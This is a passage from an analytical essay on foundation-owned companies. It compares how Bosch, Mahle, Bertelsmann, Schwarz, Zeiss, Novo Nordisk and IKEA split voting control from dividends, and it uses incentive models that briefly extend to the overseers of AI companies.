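Bosch announced in 2024 that it would buy a heating and air-conditioning business from Johnson Controls and Hitachi for $8 billion (€7.4 billion). It completed the acquisition, the largest in its history, in August 2025. The supervisory board held extra meetings about the purchase and approved it. At the time, seven of the board's ten shareholder representatives were partners in the trust.

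The price was about 40 times that year's dividend. A charity with the votes might have asked whether some of the money would do more good in hospitals and schools, and it would have had a strong stake in the answer. The partners had no such stake, so they could judge the purchase by the company's future needs, in particular whether a business that gets over 60% of its sales from cars needed a larger second line of business.

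Having no financial stake did not guarantee that the people in control made the right decision. They lose no money if the acquisition fails, and people who enjoy running a large company can find growth attractive. It is too early to judge the result. One-off costs from buying and selling businesses reduced the operating profit of Bosch's energy and building division to 0.5% of sales in 2025, and Bosch expects the market to recover only gradually. Critics of separating votes from dividends worry about decisions like this, where a control body approves a very large investment with money that economically belongs to someone else.

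### Outside capital

In the same speech, Markus Forschner said that Bosch wanted easier access to the capital markets. Previously, it could issue bonds only for a limited period after publishing its annual accounts. In 2026 it began publishing interim accounts too, so it can borrow at other times of the year. Forschner mentioned bonds and other financial instruments but no sale of shares, and he expects Bosch to finance its growth mainly from its own resources.

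Borrowing leaves the split between votes and dividends intact because bondholders receive interest but have no vote. They can still gain influence if the company struggles to repay them, so the trust's duty to protect financial independence gives it a reason to keep debt under control. The trust's comments on the new policy are not public.

Selling shares would be a harder test, because new voting shares could weaken the trust and investors might pay little for shares without votes. Kögel and Berg's doubts about finding buyers probably don't hold in general, since Danish foundations have long sold low-vote shares to the public. But those investors can sell their shares on a stock exchange, and they expect the company to care about the price. A listing would therefore expose Bosch to market pressure it has so far avoided.

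The trust has had little need to bargain with investors who could refuse to fund Bosch unless it changed course, because the company largely funds itself. In 2025 Bosch spent €7.9 billion on research and development and €4.1 billion on buildings and equipment, and still reported free cash flow of €0.3 billion.

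## Mahle, Bertelsmann and Schwarz

Three other large German groups give voting rights to bodies that own little or none of the capital. They are the car parts maker Mahle, the media company Bertelsmann, and the Schwarz Group, which owns the supermarket chains Lidl and Kaufland. At Bosch, nearly all the dividends go to a charity, and the people who cast the deciding votes gain almost nothing from them. Mahle seems to work the same way. At Bertelsmann, the founding family has half the seats in the voting company and owns 19.1% of the capital. At Schwarz, a 2021 filing lists the founder, not the charity, as the owner of nearly all the capital above Lidl.

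| Group | Capital | Votes | Members of the voting body | Date of the split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahle | Mahle foundation 99.9%, MABEG 0.1% | MABEG 100% | members of an association | December 1964 |
| Bertelsmann | four foundations 80.9%, Mohn family 19.1% | Bertelsmann Verwaltungsgesellschaft (BVG) 100% | three family representatives and three elected members | capital 1993, votes 1999 |
| Schwarz (top partnership above Lidl, May 2021) | Dieter Schwarz 99.999%, two companies 0.001% each | Dieter Schwarz, the company trust and five others, one seventh each | for the trust, a general partner who also heads the group | unclear; the charity dates from 1999 |

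### Mahle

The brothers Hermann and Ernst Mahle built their company in Stuttgart on light aluminium pistons, which replaced cast iron ones in car engines. Mahle had sales of €11.7 billion and 67,700 employees in 2024. In December 1964 the brothers gave 99.9% of their shares to a charity, the Mahle foundation. The other 0.1% and all the votes went to a small company called MABEG.

According to MAHLE Foundation's *The foundation*, the brothers wanted to keep the company from being inherited and to guarantee continuity in its management. The charity was to receive a moderate but stable share of the profits, leaving the company enough money for large investments. The brothers also admired Rudolf Steiner, the founder of the spiritual movement anthroposophy, whose lectures they first heard in 1919. Steiner wanted to end the conflict between capital and labour by changing who owned factories, but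 he rejected nationalisation. A company that belongs to a charity, and that no heir or investor can take over, fits this idea well. The charity now supports about 150 projects a year, many of them inspired by anthroposophy.

Tax probably played a part, though the charity's history does not mention it. Bosch made its split in the same city and the same year, and the 25% limit on votes that shaped that split would also have applied to the Mahle foundation.

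If dividends follow capital, MABEG receives only €1 of every €1,000 that Mahle pays out, and Bosch's industrial trust would receive 10 cents of every €1,000 that Bosch pays out, so neither body has much reason to care about the size of the dividend. MABEG has also changed from a limited company to an association, whose full name translates as "Association for Promoting and Advising the MAHLE Group". Unlike shareholders of a limited company, who can usually sell their shares or leave them to their children, members of a German association own no shares and cannot pass on their membership unless its statutes allow it. The association is therefore better suited to the brothers' aim of keeping control out of anyone's estate.

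The charity does not say in its history who chooses MABEG's members. German law requires an association to have at least seven members to register and normally lets them elect its board, but the association's own statutes determine who may join. If existing members choose new ones, MABEG renews itself as Bosch's trust does. If Mahle's managers had a say, they would help choose the people who are supposed to oversee them.

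Mahle is the closest of the three groups to Bosch in substance, since a charity receives almost all the dividends and a separate body with a negligible stake controls the votes. The founders' descendants have no votes as shareholders, whereas the Bosch family has about 7%. *MAHLE GmbH*, from the industry database MarkLines, still lists MABEG as the body that exercises the shareholders' rights.

### How Bertelsmann's votes left the founder's hands

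Carl Bertelsmann founded a publishing house in 1835. Reinhard Mohn, of the family's fifth generation, took over in 1947 and turned it into an international media company. Mohn set up a charity, the Bertelsmann Stiftung, in 1977 and transferred most of the company's capital to it in 1993. According to Bertelsmann's *Shareholder Structure*, the charity was meant to continue the family's social commitment and guarantee the company's continuity.

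For a long time Mohn kept control of Bertelsmann through his voting rights. *New Structure at Bertelsmann* (Publishers Weekly, 1999) reports that he once claimed to own "only one share of the firm, but it's the only voting share". By 1999 the charity had 68.8% of the capital and the family 20.5%. Another charity, the Zeit foundation, held most of the remainder with matching votes. That year Mohn, then 78, handed over the votes on the charity's and family's combined 89.3%. Between 1993 and 1999, the charity owned most of Bertelsmann, but Mohn still voted the charity's shares.

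The votes went to Bertelsmann Verwaltungsgesellschaft, or BVG, a company created to hold them. Bertelsmann's *Continuity and Autonomy/Independence for the Company* dates the transfer to 1 July 1999 and gives continuity and independence from outside influences as the reason. BVG has since gained control of the remaining votes.

BVG has to control two companies, because Bertelsmann is now a partnership limited by shares. In this German legal form, shareholders provide the capital and a general partner runs the business. Bertelsmann's general partner is another company, Bertelsmann Management SE. BVG can choose the managers because it controls all the votes in both companies. The shareholders' votes alone would not give it that power.

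### A family inside the voting company

BVG has six members. Three represent the Mohn family, and Bertelsmann describes the others as elected but doesn't say who elects them. *The Mohn family*, a profile on a website about media ownership, names the family's three representatives as Christoph, Brigitte and Liz Mohn. It adds that Christoph Mohn has a veto as chair and so ultimately controls the group.

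That last claim goes a little too far, because a veto lets its holder block a decision but not force one through. The three family members can stop BVG from selling part of the business or replacing the supervisors, but if BVG decides by majority, they need the vote of at least one of the other three members to do either. That vote may not be hard to get, particularly if the family has a say in electing the other members.

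The family also has influence at other levels of the company. Christoph Mohn already chaired the supervisory board when Bertelsmann announced that he would also chair BVG's steering committee from June 2021. He therefore leads both the body that votes at shareholders' meetings and the board that monitors the managers. Another family member joined the executive board at the start of 2024. Bertelsmann's rules forbid anyone to sit on the executive board and a supervisory board at the same time, but relatives can sit on different boards.

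The Bosch family has a say in Bosch's decisions but cannot block them, whereas the Mohn family has half the seats in the body that holds all the votes at Bertelsmann. A family can keep control of a company without owning most of its shares or holding any votes in its own name, if it can fill enough seats in the entity that votes for all shareholders.

This matters for valuation dependence because the Mohns also own a large stake in the company. If a decision benefited the public but reduced Bertelsmann's value by €1 billion, the family would lose €191 million. If Bosch's value fell by the same amount, the industrial trust's shares would lose about €100,000. BVG has no economic interest in the shares it votes, but its decisions can still depend on the company's value because some of the people who decide how it votes are large owners.

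BVG's task is to ensure continuity, preserve the corporate culture that Reinhard Mohn developed, and represent the interests of the foundations and the family as shareholders. Bertelsmann does not claim that BVG is financially disinterested, and its *Corporate Governance* also obliges the company's boards to increase the company's value in the long term. BVG is better understood as a joint representative of the owners than as a check on them. A family with an interest in long-term value may control a media company well, but the case for separating votes from money calls for a controller without that financial interest.

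Charity may also receive less than the foundations' 80.9% suggests. One of the four foundations is called BVG-Familienstiftung, and in Germany a *Familienstiftung* normally supports a family and does not qualify as a charity. Bertelsmann does not break down the 80.9% by foundation in its summary. Most of the capital probably still serves charitable purposes, since Mohn gave more than two thirds of it to the Bertelsmann Stiftung.

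### Tax relief and family influence

The main public criticism of Bertelsmann's arrangement is that the family received tax relief for giving the company away but kept its influence over it. The encyclopedia entry *Bertelsmann AG* lists tax considerations, social responsibility and continuity among the reasons for the 1993 transfer. This is weak evidence of Mohn's motives, but the tax advantage is easy to explain.

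If an owner leaves shares worth €1 billion to a child, German inheritance tax can take up to 30%, or €300 million, although large reliefs exist for family businesses. A gift to a charity is exempt. The state forgoes the tax because the owner has given up a fortune for the public good. Critics object when the owner gives up only part of the shares' value. The charity receives the dividends, but the family still decides who runs the company and never has to sell shares to pay the tax.

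The tax saving cannot make such a gift profitable. A child who inherits shares worth €1 billion and pays €300 million in tax still has €700 million, whereas a child whose parent gave all the shares to charity has none. At Bertelsmann, if dividends are paid in proportion to capital, the foundations are entitled to about €81 of every €100 and the Mohns to €19. A family that only wanted to be rich would have kept the shares, but the gift suited a family that mainly wanted to keep the company together under its influence, because the exemption removed a tax bill that might have forced it to sell.

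The Bertelsmann Stiftung runs projects on education, economic and social policy, health and international understanding. *The Mohn family* reports that critics also regularly accuse the charity of exerting political influence. If they are right, the family's influence extends beyond the media company to a think tank that the company's untaxed dividends help to fund.

The statutes of the Bertelsmann Stiftung (2025) commit the charity to "the exclusive and direct pursuit of non-profit purposes", and the company calls it independent. This answers the suspicion that the family treats the charity's money as its own, but not the complaint about votes, because a charity can spend every euro properly while BVG controls the company that pays it. The charity could answer that complaint by showing that BVG's three non-family members are independent of the family, or by taking a larger part in choosing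 them.

Bertelsmann's formal structure resembles Bosch's, with charitable foundations holding most of the capital and a separate entity holding the votes. But the Mohns, unlike the Bosch family, have kept substantial money and power.

### Schwarz and the missing charity

The Schwarz Group is much larger than the other two. Its *Who We Are* reports sales of €185.6 billion and 604,000 employees for the 2025 financial year. Its main bodies are a charity, the Dieter Schwarz Stiftung, and a partnership, Schwarz Unternehmenstreuhand ("company trust"). Their names suggest the same structure as Bosch's, in which the charity has the capital and the partnership has the votes.

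A filing in Slovakia contradicts this. Companies that do business with the Slovak state must disclose who ultimately owns them, and in May 2021 the lawyer Pavol Rak traced the owners of Lidl's Slovak subsidiary in the Register partnerov verejného sektora's *Verifikačný dokument*. The chain runs from the subsidiary through two holding companies to Lidl Stiftung & Co. KG, which is a partnership despite its name, and then through three more partnerships to Dieter Schwarz.

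The partnerships in this chain own 99.98%, 100% and 100% of the capital at successive levels, and Dieter Schwarz personally owns 99.999% of the last one, Schwarz Beteiligungs-KG. Multiplying these figures gives him about 99.98% of the capital of Lidl Stiftung & Co. KG. The Dieter Schwarz Stiftung does not appear in the chain. Rak therefore names Dieter Schwarz as the only beneficial owner.

The votes are far more scattered. In the top partnership, seven parties each have one seventh of the votes: Dieter Schwarz, the company trust, a foundation, a partnership called PVG, a German asset management company and two Swiss companies. If a simple majority decides, four must agree, so neither Schwarz nor the trust can win a vote alone. Further down, PVG has a third of the votes in one partnership and 49.9% in Lidl Stiftung & Co. KG, but owns no capital in either. PVG belongs, through a nonprofit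 company, to a firm with three equal shareholders, whom Rak does not name.

Schwarz therefore does separate votes from capital, but in 2021 the founder held nearly all the capital. He has given most of the formal votes to others, perhaps to prepare for his death, so that people he trusts can continue the business whoever inherits the capital.

The founder may have had much more power than one vote in seven suggests. The other voting entities could be run by people he chose, and he was a general partner of PVG, although without votes there. Rak was looking for an owner with more than 25% of the economic interest and found one, so the filing is better evidence of who owned the capital than of who made decisions. It also covers only the companies above Lidl in Slovakia, and the group may have changed its structure since. The French news site Linternaute still counted the founder among Germany's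 richest people in *Le fondateur de Lidl, Dieter Schwarz, n'est plus l'Allemand le plus riche* (2026). This is consistent with personal ownership, though rich lists sometimes include companies that a person controls without owning.

The charity does receive money from the business. The encyclopedia entry *Dieter Schwarz Foundation* dates the charity to 1999 and describes it as funded by distributions from the Lidl and Kaufland sides of the group. But if the charity owns no capital, it depends on whoever decides to make those distributions. Bosch's charity, by contrast, is entitled to most of any dividend that Bosch pays.

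### The trust and the managers at Schwarz

Gerd Chrzanowski, the retail executive who spent a year in Bosch's industrial trust, is the general partner of Schwarz Unternehmenstreuhand, according to the German parliament's lobby register (*Schwarz Unternehmenstreuhand KG*, 2023). Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Gerd Chrzanowski* reports that he also runs the group, and he signs its publications as "General Partner of Schwarz Group". He therefore both leads the business and legally represents the trust, whereas Bosch's chief executive is only one of ten partners in Bosch's trust.

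The lobby register is another sign that the trust is part of the management. The trust registered an interest in 51 policy areas, from food safety and retail to data protection and nature conservation, and offered politicians its expertise. The head office of a retail group would have reason to do this, but a body that only voted shares would have little. Neither the lobby register nor the Slovak filing shows who appoints the trust's partners.

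The trust and the charity have also had close personal links. Richard Lohmiller, a former chief executive of Kaufland Germany, ended his career as a member of the trust. His wife, Silke Lohmiller, moved from a senior post in the group to the charity about ten years ago and became a managing director there (Schwarz Group, 2026). The couple died in a plane crash in May 2026. There is no suggestion that either acted improperly in these roles, but a charity whose leaders come from the company, and may be married to its controllers, is less likely to press them for more money or to criticise the business.

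Dieter Schwarz turned 87 in September 2026. If his capital goes to the charity and the votes stay with the trust and the other voting entities, the group will resemble Bosch in who receives the profits, but it would still lack a control body clearly separate from the chief executive.

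## The case for keeping votes and dividends together: Zeiss and the Danish foundations

If Bosch's managers waste €1 billion, the charity bears about €940 million of the loss but has no votes, so it can't replace them. The industrial trust, which has the votes, bears only about €100,000. People who favor a single holder of both votes and dividends consider this a poor design because the party with the most to lose has no power to intervene.

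### Why a stake might make a better controller

Shareholders have a claim on what is left once a company has paid its employees, suppliers, lenders and taxes. In the classic theory of corporate governance, as Thomsen describes it, they monitor managers because waste comes out of their money. A foundation's board members lack this motive because none of the money is theirs.

According to Thomsen's earlier survey, the economists Eugene Fama and Michael Jensen thought in 1983 that a body without owners suits charity, because donors can trust that nobody will pocket their gifts as profit. But they thought such a body would be an oddity as the owner of a business and could hardly survive without tax advantages. Their objection applies to every foundation-owned company, though a foundation that receives dividends at least loses money when the company does badly, unlike a control body without shares.

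A controller can also gain from decisions that harm the company. It might get jobs for its friends, higher fees or the prestige of running a bigger group, or it might simply avoid an unpleasant argument with the managers. Let b be the value of this private benefit, s the controller's share of the company and L the company's loss. A controller who cares only about its own money accepts the benefit when

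b > s·L

The largest loss it would tolerate is therefore b divided by s. For a private benefit of $1 million, this gives:

| Controller's share of the company | Largest loss it would tolerate |
|---|---|
| 50% | $2 million |
| 25% | $4 million |
| 5% | $20 million |
| 1% | $100 million |
| 0.01%, as at Bosch's industrial trust | $10 billion |
| none | no limit |

The law professors Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel apply this reasoning to founders of listed companies in *The Perils of Small-Minority Controllers* (2019). They argue that a founder who keeps control while selling most of the shares becomes more dangerous to other investors as the founder's stake shrinks. In the table, cutting the stake from 50% to 25% adds $2 million to the tolerable loss, while cutting it from 5% to 1% adds $80 million.

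Supervising managers also takes effort. If an investigation costs the controller $3 million and saves the company $50 million, a controller with 28% of the shares should go ahead, because its share of the savings is $14 million. A controller with 0.01% would get back only $5,000, so it has no financial reason to investigate.

A stake in the company discourages an overseer from both waste and caution. In the earlier model of an AI company's overseer, one with 25% of the shares refused a delay that would bring the public a benefit of $5 billion but cost the company $40 billion, because its own share of the loss would be $10 billion. An overseer with 5% would lose only $2 billion and would order the delay. It would also turn down a private benefit of $1 million if that cost the company more than $20 million. On these numbers, a modest stake works better than a large one or none. The result is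 fragile, because a charity that values each dollar of its grants at three dollars of public benefit would count the $2 billion loss as $6 billion and refuse the delay, even with a 5% stake.

Dividends can also pay for expertise. Novo Holdings, the investment company of the Danish foundation that controls the drug maker Novo Nordisk, has offices in seven cities and invests in health and biotechnology companies at every stage of development. It had 205 employees in 2024, according to its *Performance report 2024*. Bosch's trust, with dividends of perhaps €29,000 a year, could not pay one analyst out of its own income. But this is an argument for giving a control body a budget, which could equally come from an endowment invested elsewhere.

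A more serious weakness is that the people who vote a foundation's stake do not own it. Foundation directors in Denmark receive fixed fees, so their personal s is zero, just as it would be in a control body without shares. The argument from incentives works only if they mind losing the foundation's money almost as much as their own. They may well mind, since a smaller budget means turning down researchers and hospitals. Hansmann and Thomsen suggest that directors are also motivated by coming to identify with their role as stand-ins for the company's founder. But directors could identify with that role whether or not the body they serve on receives dividends, so this motive is no particular reason to keep votes and dividends together.

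### Zeiss: one owner, separate decisions

The scientist and entrepreneur Ernst Abbe created the Carl-Zeiss-Stiftung in Jena in 1889. The foundation became the sole owner of the Zeiss optical works in 1891 and of the glassmaker Schott in 1919. When Abbe gave the employees its statute in 1896, he hoped both works would flourish to the advantage of everyone who joined them and "to the service of the common weal" (quoted in Carl-Zeiss-Stiftung, 2021, English edition). After both Jena businesses were expropriated in 1948, the foundation started again in West Germany, and large parts of the eastern works rejoined it after reunification.

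Until 2004 Zeiss and Schott were legally part of the foundation, so they had no shares, and there were no votes or dividends to separate. A reform that year turned them into independent stock companies with the foundation as sole shareholder, as the Carl-Zeiss-Stiftung's *Structure* explains. The reform separated the foundation from the management of the businesses but kept votes and dividends together, because the foundation has 100% of both.

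Inside the foundation, however, different people vote the shares and spend the money. The current statute, published by the Carl-Zeiss-Stiftung (2024), sets up three bodies:

- The Foundation Administration consists of the ministers responsible for universities in two German states, Baden-Württemberg and Thuringia. They spend the dividends, mainly on scientific research and teaching.
- The Shareholder Council has three members with experience of running or supervising international companies. It votes the shares and decides the dividend.
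- The Management Advisory Board consists of the executives of Zeiss and Schott. It advises the other two and has a right to comment before the ministers appoint or dismiss council members.

The ministers appoint all three council members for terms of up to five years, although a science funding association and the chambers of commerce each propose one of them. The ministers need an important reason to dismiss a member early or to reject the council's candidates for the companies' supervisory boards. If the two ministers cannot agree on how to spend the money, either can refer the matter to the council, which eventually decides. The people who control the votes and the people who spend the money are therefore much less separate than at Bosch, where the charity has no power to appoint the trust's partners.

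The council's chair must sit on both companies' supervisory boards and should lead them, but the other two members may not join either board. Two of the three members can therefore judge the supervisors from outside. Michael Bolle, the chair since 2022, was previously chief technology officer at Bosch (*Dr. Michael Bolle becomes new Chairman of the Shareholder Council*, 2021).

The statute limits how much the council can pay out. It cannot pay anything if a company's equity is 20% or less of its balance sheet. The permitted range then rises in steps, reaching 5% to 14% of the year's profit for a company with more than 40% equity. If such a company earns €500 million, the foundation receives between €25 million and €70 million. The formula would yield nothing after a loss, whereas Bosch paid its largest dividend of recent years in a loss-making year.

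The foundation may not sell its shares or let outside investors into either parent company unless a company's survival is at risk and both ministers and all three council members agree. Even then, the money goes to the endangered company or, after a complete sale, to the other company, so the ministers cannot spend it on science. The sale ban is not one of the statute's unalterable clauses, but to change it the ministers would have to show that circumstances had made it unworkable or contrary to Abbe's intentions, and get the approval of the state's foundation authority. Any employee could challenge the change in court.

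Under these rules, the foundation depends much less on the companies' value than its full ownership suggests. If withdrawing a faulty product cut Zeiss's profit by €100 million, the foundation's dividend would fall by no more than €14 million, even though it owns all of Zeiss. A rise in Zeiss's estimated market value gives the ministers no extra money to spend unless profits also rise. Council members receive fixed fees, so they do not gain personally from higher profits.

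Zeiss is therefore a serious alternative to the Bosch model. A founder who worries about valuation dependence can cap the dividend, forbid share sales and have different people cast the votes and spend the dividends, all within one foundation. But the companies cannot raise money by selling shares in the parent companies, except to survive. The Carl-Zeiss-Stiftung also says it cannot qualify for a charity's tax privileges, because preserving the two companies is one of its purposes. At Bosch, the executors took the votes away from the charity largely to secure such privileges.

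### How Danish foundations keep control with a quarter of the capital

Zeiss's foundation controls its companies by owning all of their shares. Large Danish foundations usually control listed companies with far less capital, by keeping the high-vote A shares and leaving B shares to the public.

Novo Nordisk's A shares have a total face value of DKK 107.5 million and its B shares DKK 339.0 million. For the same face value, an A share has ten times as many votes as a B share (Novo Nordisk). The A shares therefore make up 24% of the capital but carry 76% of the votes. The foundation owns all the A shares and some B shares through Novo Holdings, which gives it 28.1% of the capital and 77.3% of the votes. The foundation also has 25.5% of the capital and 63.4% of the votes in Novonesis, which makes enzymes and microorganisms for industry.

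The foundation's articles forbid it to sell the A shares and require it to keep control of both companies. It could sell every B share it owns in Novo Nordisk and still have 76% of the votes with only 24% of the capital. In that sense, Danish foundations separate votes from economic ownership, leaving outside investors with a smaller share of the votes than of the capital. But they keep control and dividends together, since the foundation that elects the directors also gets part of its income from the company.

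The Novo Nordisk Foundation also keeps investments and grants partly separate. Novo Holdings manages the shares and other investments, and the foundation's own staff manage the grants. But according to the foundation's *Annual Report 2025*, its board elects the board of Novo Holdings, sets the overall financial strategy and makes the grant decisions. The foundation's board is therefore ultimately responsible for both investments and grants, whereas at Zeiss two ministers and a separate council share the work.

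A stake of 28% gives the foundation a strong interest in how the company performs and allows it to help when the company needs capital. The foundation's board has to build up reserves so that it can take part, if it wishes, when Novo Nordisk or Novonesis issues new shares. A control body with no money could not do this, so its company would have to turn to outside investors, who might want votes in return. Thomsen still considers limited access to new equity the main weakness of the Danish model, because foundations are reluctant to issue shares that would dilute their control.

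### A new board for Novo Nordisk

Novo Nordisk's weight-loss drug Wegovy and diabetes drug Ozempic briefly made it the most valuable company in Europe. Its American rival Eli Lilly then overtook it in the market for weight-loss drugs, and copies of Wegovy spread while supplies were short. *Novo chairman to step down in board rift over pace of change* (Hipwell and Parker, 2025) reports that by October 2025 Novo Nordisk's shares had fallen by 56% in a year.

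The foundation had started to intervene in the spring. In May, after talks between the leaders of both boards, Novo Nordisk announced that it would replace its chief executive, Lars Fruergaard Jørgensen, and the foundation supported the decision. The foundation's chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, who had run Novo Nordisk from 2000 to 2016, joined the company's board as an observer. The new chief executive, Mike Doustdar, took over in August and planned to cut the workforce by 11%.

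The directors then proposed adding a few people with new skills and otherwise keeping the board as it was, but the foundation wanted a more extensive change, according to Novo Nordisk's announcement of 21 October 2025. The foundation also refused to wait for the annual meeting in March. Sørensen told analysts that the board had been too slow to recognise how the American market was changing, and called the outcome "a huge failure".

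Seven of the board's twelve members left at an extraordinary meeting on 14 November, including the chair, Helge Lund, and the vice chair. Of the eight directors whom shareholders had elected, only Kasim Kutay, the chief executive of Novo Holdings, stayed. The foundation held 77% of the votes, enough to guarantee the result, and the meeting elected Sørensen as chair along with three other new directors.

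Other investors were less enthusiastic. The shares fell by 2.4% on the day of the announcement. Particle.news, a news aggregator, reports that Norges Bank's investment arm abstained and that CalSTRS, the California teachers' pension fund, voted against the new directors. After the meeting, Novo Nordisk considered only two of its five shareholder-elected directors independent. The company had planned to restore an independent majority in March 2026, when shareholders elected three more directors.

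Sørensen now chairs both the foundation and the company. The foundation admits this breaks the group's own governance principles and says it will last no more than two to three years. In the meantime, Sørensen is responsible for the company's recovery and also leads the body that would have to replace him as company chair if the recovery failed.

### Discipline and valuation dependence

The change of board is good evidence that a foundation can discipline a company. The vote came less than four weeks after the public announcement, and no group of outside investors could have forced or prevented it. The foundation also had people who understood the business, though Sørensen learned it by running Novo Nordisk, not through anything dividends had paid for.

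It is harder to show that the stake caused the intervention. A control body with the same votes and no dividends could have made the same change. Bosch made a loss in 2025, and no comparable upheaval there has become public. But its managers were already cutting costs, so the trust may have seen no reason to act.

The foundation's finances offer a better clue. The table combines figures from its annual report and Novo Holdings.

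| DKK billion | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Novo Nordisk's net profit | 101.0 | 102.4 |
| Market value of all assets managed by Novo Holdings | 1,060 | 694 |
| Dividends to Novo Holdings from Novo Nordisk and Novonesis | 13.0 | 15.4 |
| Novo Holdings' gain from selling Novo Nordisk shares | 10.1 | 0 |
| Foundation's grants, after adjustments | 8.1 | 10.8 |

Novo Nordisk's profit rose slightly in the year the foundation replaced the company's board, but its market value had collapsed, cutting the wealth that Novo Holdings managed by about a third. Novo Holdings also lost a source of cash when Novo Nordisk stopped buying back shares. This fits valuation dependence but does not prove it, because even a controller with no economic stake could have seen from the falling share price that investors expected trouble. Novo Nordisk itself later forecast that sales and operating profit would fall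 by 4% to 12% in 2026.

The grant budget was probably not the immediate reason. Grants rose by a third in 2025, and the foundation expected to award even more in 2026. Novo Holdings had DKK 238 billion in other investments. Ignoring debts, that would cover about 20 years of grants at the 2025 level, even if the investments earned nothing. About half of Novo Holdings' results over the past decade have come from these investments. A foundation that diversifies can keep its voting shares and still become less dependent on one company, but a loss of DKK 366 billion in a year shows that the Novo Nordisk Foundation still depends heavily on Novo Nordisk.

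The Novo Nordisk Foundation's public reasons for the change were commercial. It wanted Sørensen to support the company's transformation and help it regain growth, and argued that a quick change was best for the company and its shareholders (Novo Nordisk Foundation, 2025). It did not mention cheaper medicines, although reducing inequality in health is one of its aims. A statement about a listed company's board would normally be addressed to shareholders, so it is weak evidence of what the foundation's directors discussed in private. The directors may also have seen no conflict between commercial and health aims, since selling more diabetes drugs usually helps patients as well as the foundation. OpenAI similarly says that its mission and its commercial success advance together.

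The foundation most plausibly showed both useful discipline and valuation dependence. A large loss gave it a reason to examine the board's work, and its conclusions may well have been right. But a stake supplies this reason only when the company is losing value. Between 2020 and 2023, the assets managed by Novo Holdings grew from DKK 457 billion to DKK 1,114 billion. Sørensen later blamed the old board for letting the company expand too much. The foundation had enough votes to replace that board at any time, but did so only after the shares had fallen. An AI company's overseer might have to stop a product that was making the company more valuable, and a stake would then give the overseer a reason to wait.

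## IKEA's division among the INGKA, IKEA and Interogo foundations

At Zeiss, the ministers who spend the dividends also appoint the people who vote the shares. Ingvar Kamprad, who founded the furniture retailer IKEA in Sweden in 1943, separated these two jobs more fully by giving them to different foundations. He also divided the business, so the company that runs most of the stores and the company that owns the brand have different owners, though each owner both votes its company's shares and receives the dividends.

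### Two companies and five foundations

Most IKEA stores belong to Ingka Group, the largest of 12 franchisees that pay to trade under the IKEA name. It makes just under 90% of IKEA's retail sales. Inter IKEA Group owns the brand and the "IKEA Concept", the retail system that every store follows, and supplies the products. The two groups have the same founder but different management and owners, according to Ingka Group's *How we are organised*.

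| Foundation | Main role | Use of its money |
|---|---|---|
| INGKA Foundation | owns Ingka Group | passes dividends to the IMAS Foundation |
| IMAS Foundation | invests | secures future funding for the IKEA Foundation |
| IKEA Foundation | makes grants | climate projects and emergency relief |
| Inter IKEA Foundation | owns Inter IKEA Group | protects the IKEA Concept |
| Interogo Foundation | owns the investment company Interogo Holding | reserve for the IKEA Concept |

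Kamprad set up the first three foundations together in 1982, as the OECD notes. They are Dutch *stichtingen*, a legal form that trust offices also use, but for a different purpose.

The Interogo Foundation, established in Liechtenstein in 1989, owned the IKEA brand until September 2023, when the Inter IKEA Foundation separated from it, according to doc.surf's encyclopedia entry *Inter IKEA Foundation*. Older accounts therefore name the Interogo Foundation as the owner. Both foundations still aim to secure the independence and long life of the IKEA Concept, but only the Inter IKEA Foundation owns the business. The Interogo Foundation keeps a financial reserve "for rainy days", according to its *In brief*.

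Dividing the stores from the brand limits what either owner can do alone. The INGKA Foundation owns the company that sells most of IKEA's furniture, but it has no vote on the furniture's design or on what Inter IKEA charges for it. A bidder who acquired the stores would still need Inter IKEA's permission to use the IKEA name.

### Where €100 of sales goes

The year that ended in August 2025 is the most recent with full figures for both groups. In the following year, IKEA's retail sales fell by 2% to €43.8 billion (Neerman, *Ikea sales drop for the third consecutive year*, 2026), while Ingka's net profit rose (Teraz.sk, *Prevádzkovateľ Ikea zvýšil vo finančnom roku 2026 čistý zisk*, 2026).

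Suppose customers spend €100 in an Ingka store, not counting sales tax. Ingka pays Inter IKEA €3 of this as a franchise fee and also buys its goods from Inter IKEA. Inter IKEA Group's *FY25 financial results* put its sales of goods at €24.9 billion, or about €56 for every €100 of IKEA's retail sales worldwide. So roughly €59 goes to Inter IKEA, which spends most of it on suppliers, factories and transport. Ingka spends most of the remaining €41 on wages, buildings and other costs of running stores.

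| Out of every €100 of sales | Ingka Group (stores) | Inter IKEA Group (brand and supply) |
|---|---|---|
| Tax on profits | €1.66 | €0.93 |
| Profit after tax | €3.40 | €3.35 |
| Kept in the company | €2.89 | about €0.20 |
| Dividend to its foundation | €0.51 | about €3.15 |

The left column uses the accounts of Ingka Group (2025), with revenue of €41.5 billion and a net profit of €1,411 million. It slightly overstates the stores' profitability, because about €1.50 of their profit before tax was financial income. The right column divides Inter IKEA's results by IKEA's worldwide retail sales of €44.6 billion.

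The two halves of IKEA earn almost the same profit on each €100 of sales, but they pay very different shares of it to their foundations. Ingka reinvests 85% of its profit and pays 15%, about €212 million, to the INGKA Foundation, which funds charity. Inter IKEA made a profit of €1.5 billion and, according to the notes to Inter IKEA Group's balance sheet, is distributing €1.4 billion of it to the Inter IKEA Foundation, which exists to protect the IKEA Concept. For each €100 of sales, the Inter IKEA Foundation therefore receives about six times as much as the INGKA Foundation.

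The IKEA Foundation paid out €404 million in grants in 2025, according to its *Annual Review 2025* (2026). This is about €0.97 for every €100 of Ingka's revenue, nearly twice the dividend. The difference presumably comes from the IMAS Foundation, which has been investing earlier dividends. INGKA Foundation's *Long-term stewardship to create positive change* describes this arrangement as a way to secure long-term funding.

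Without these investments, the grant budget would be far less stable. Ingka's net profit was €806 million in the year to August 2024. A 15% payout would give a dividend of €121 million, less than a third of the grants paid in 2025.

### A grant-maker with no shares

Bosch removed the voting rights from the shares its charity owns. At IKEA, Kamprad instead separated ownership from grant-making. The INGKA Foundation is Ingka's only shareholder, so it has all the votes and receives all the dividends, while the IKEA Foundation makes grants and has no shares or votes. In the earlier model, the INGKA Foundation's share of any loss in Ingka's value is therefore 100%.

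This leaves the IKEA Foundation in a weaker position than Bosch's charity, whose shares entitle it to most of Bosch's dividend. The IKEA Foundation has no such claim on Ingka's dividends and depends on what the INGKA and IMAS foundations give it. The INGKA Foundation may spend its money only on its charitable purpose, but that purpose does not determine how much it must spend each year. It can also put money back into the stores, according to Ingka Group's *FAQ*.

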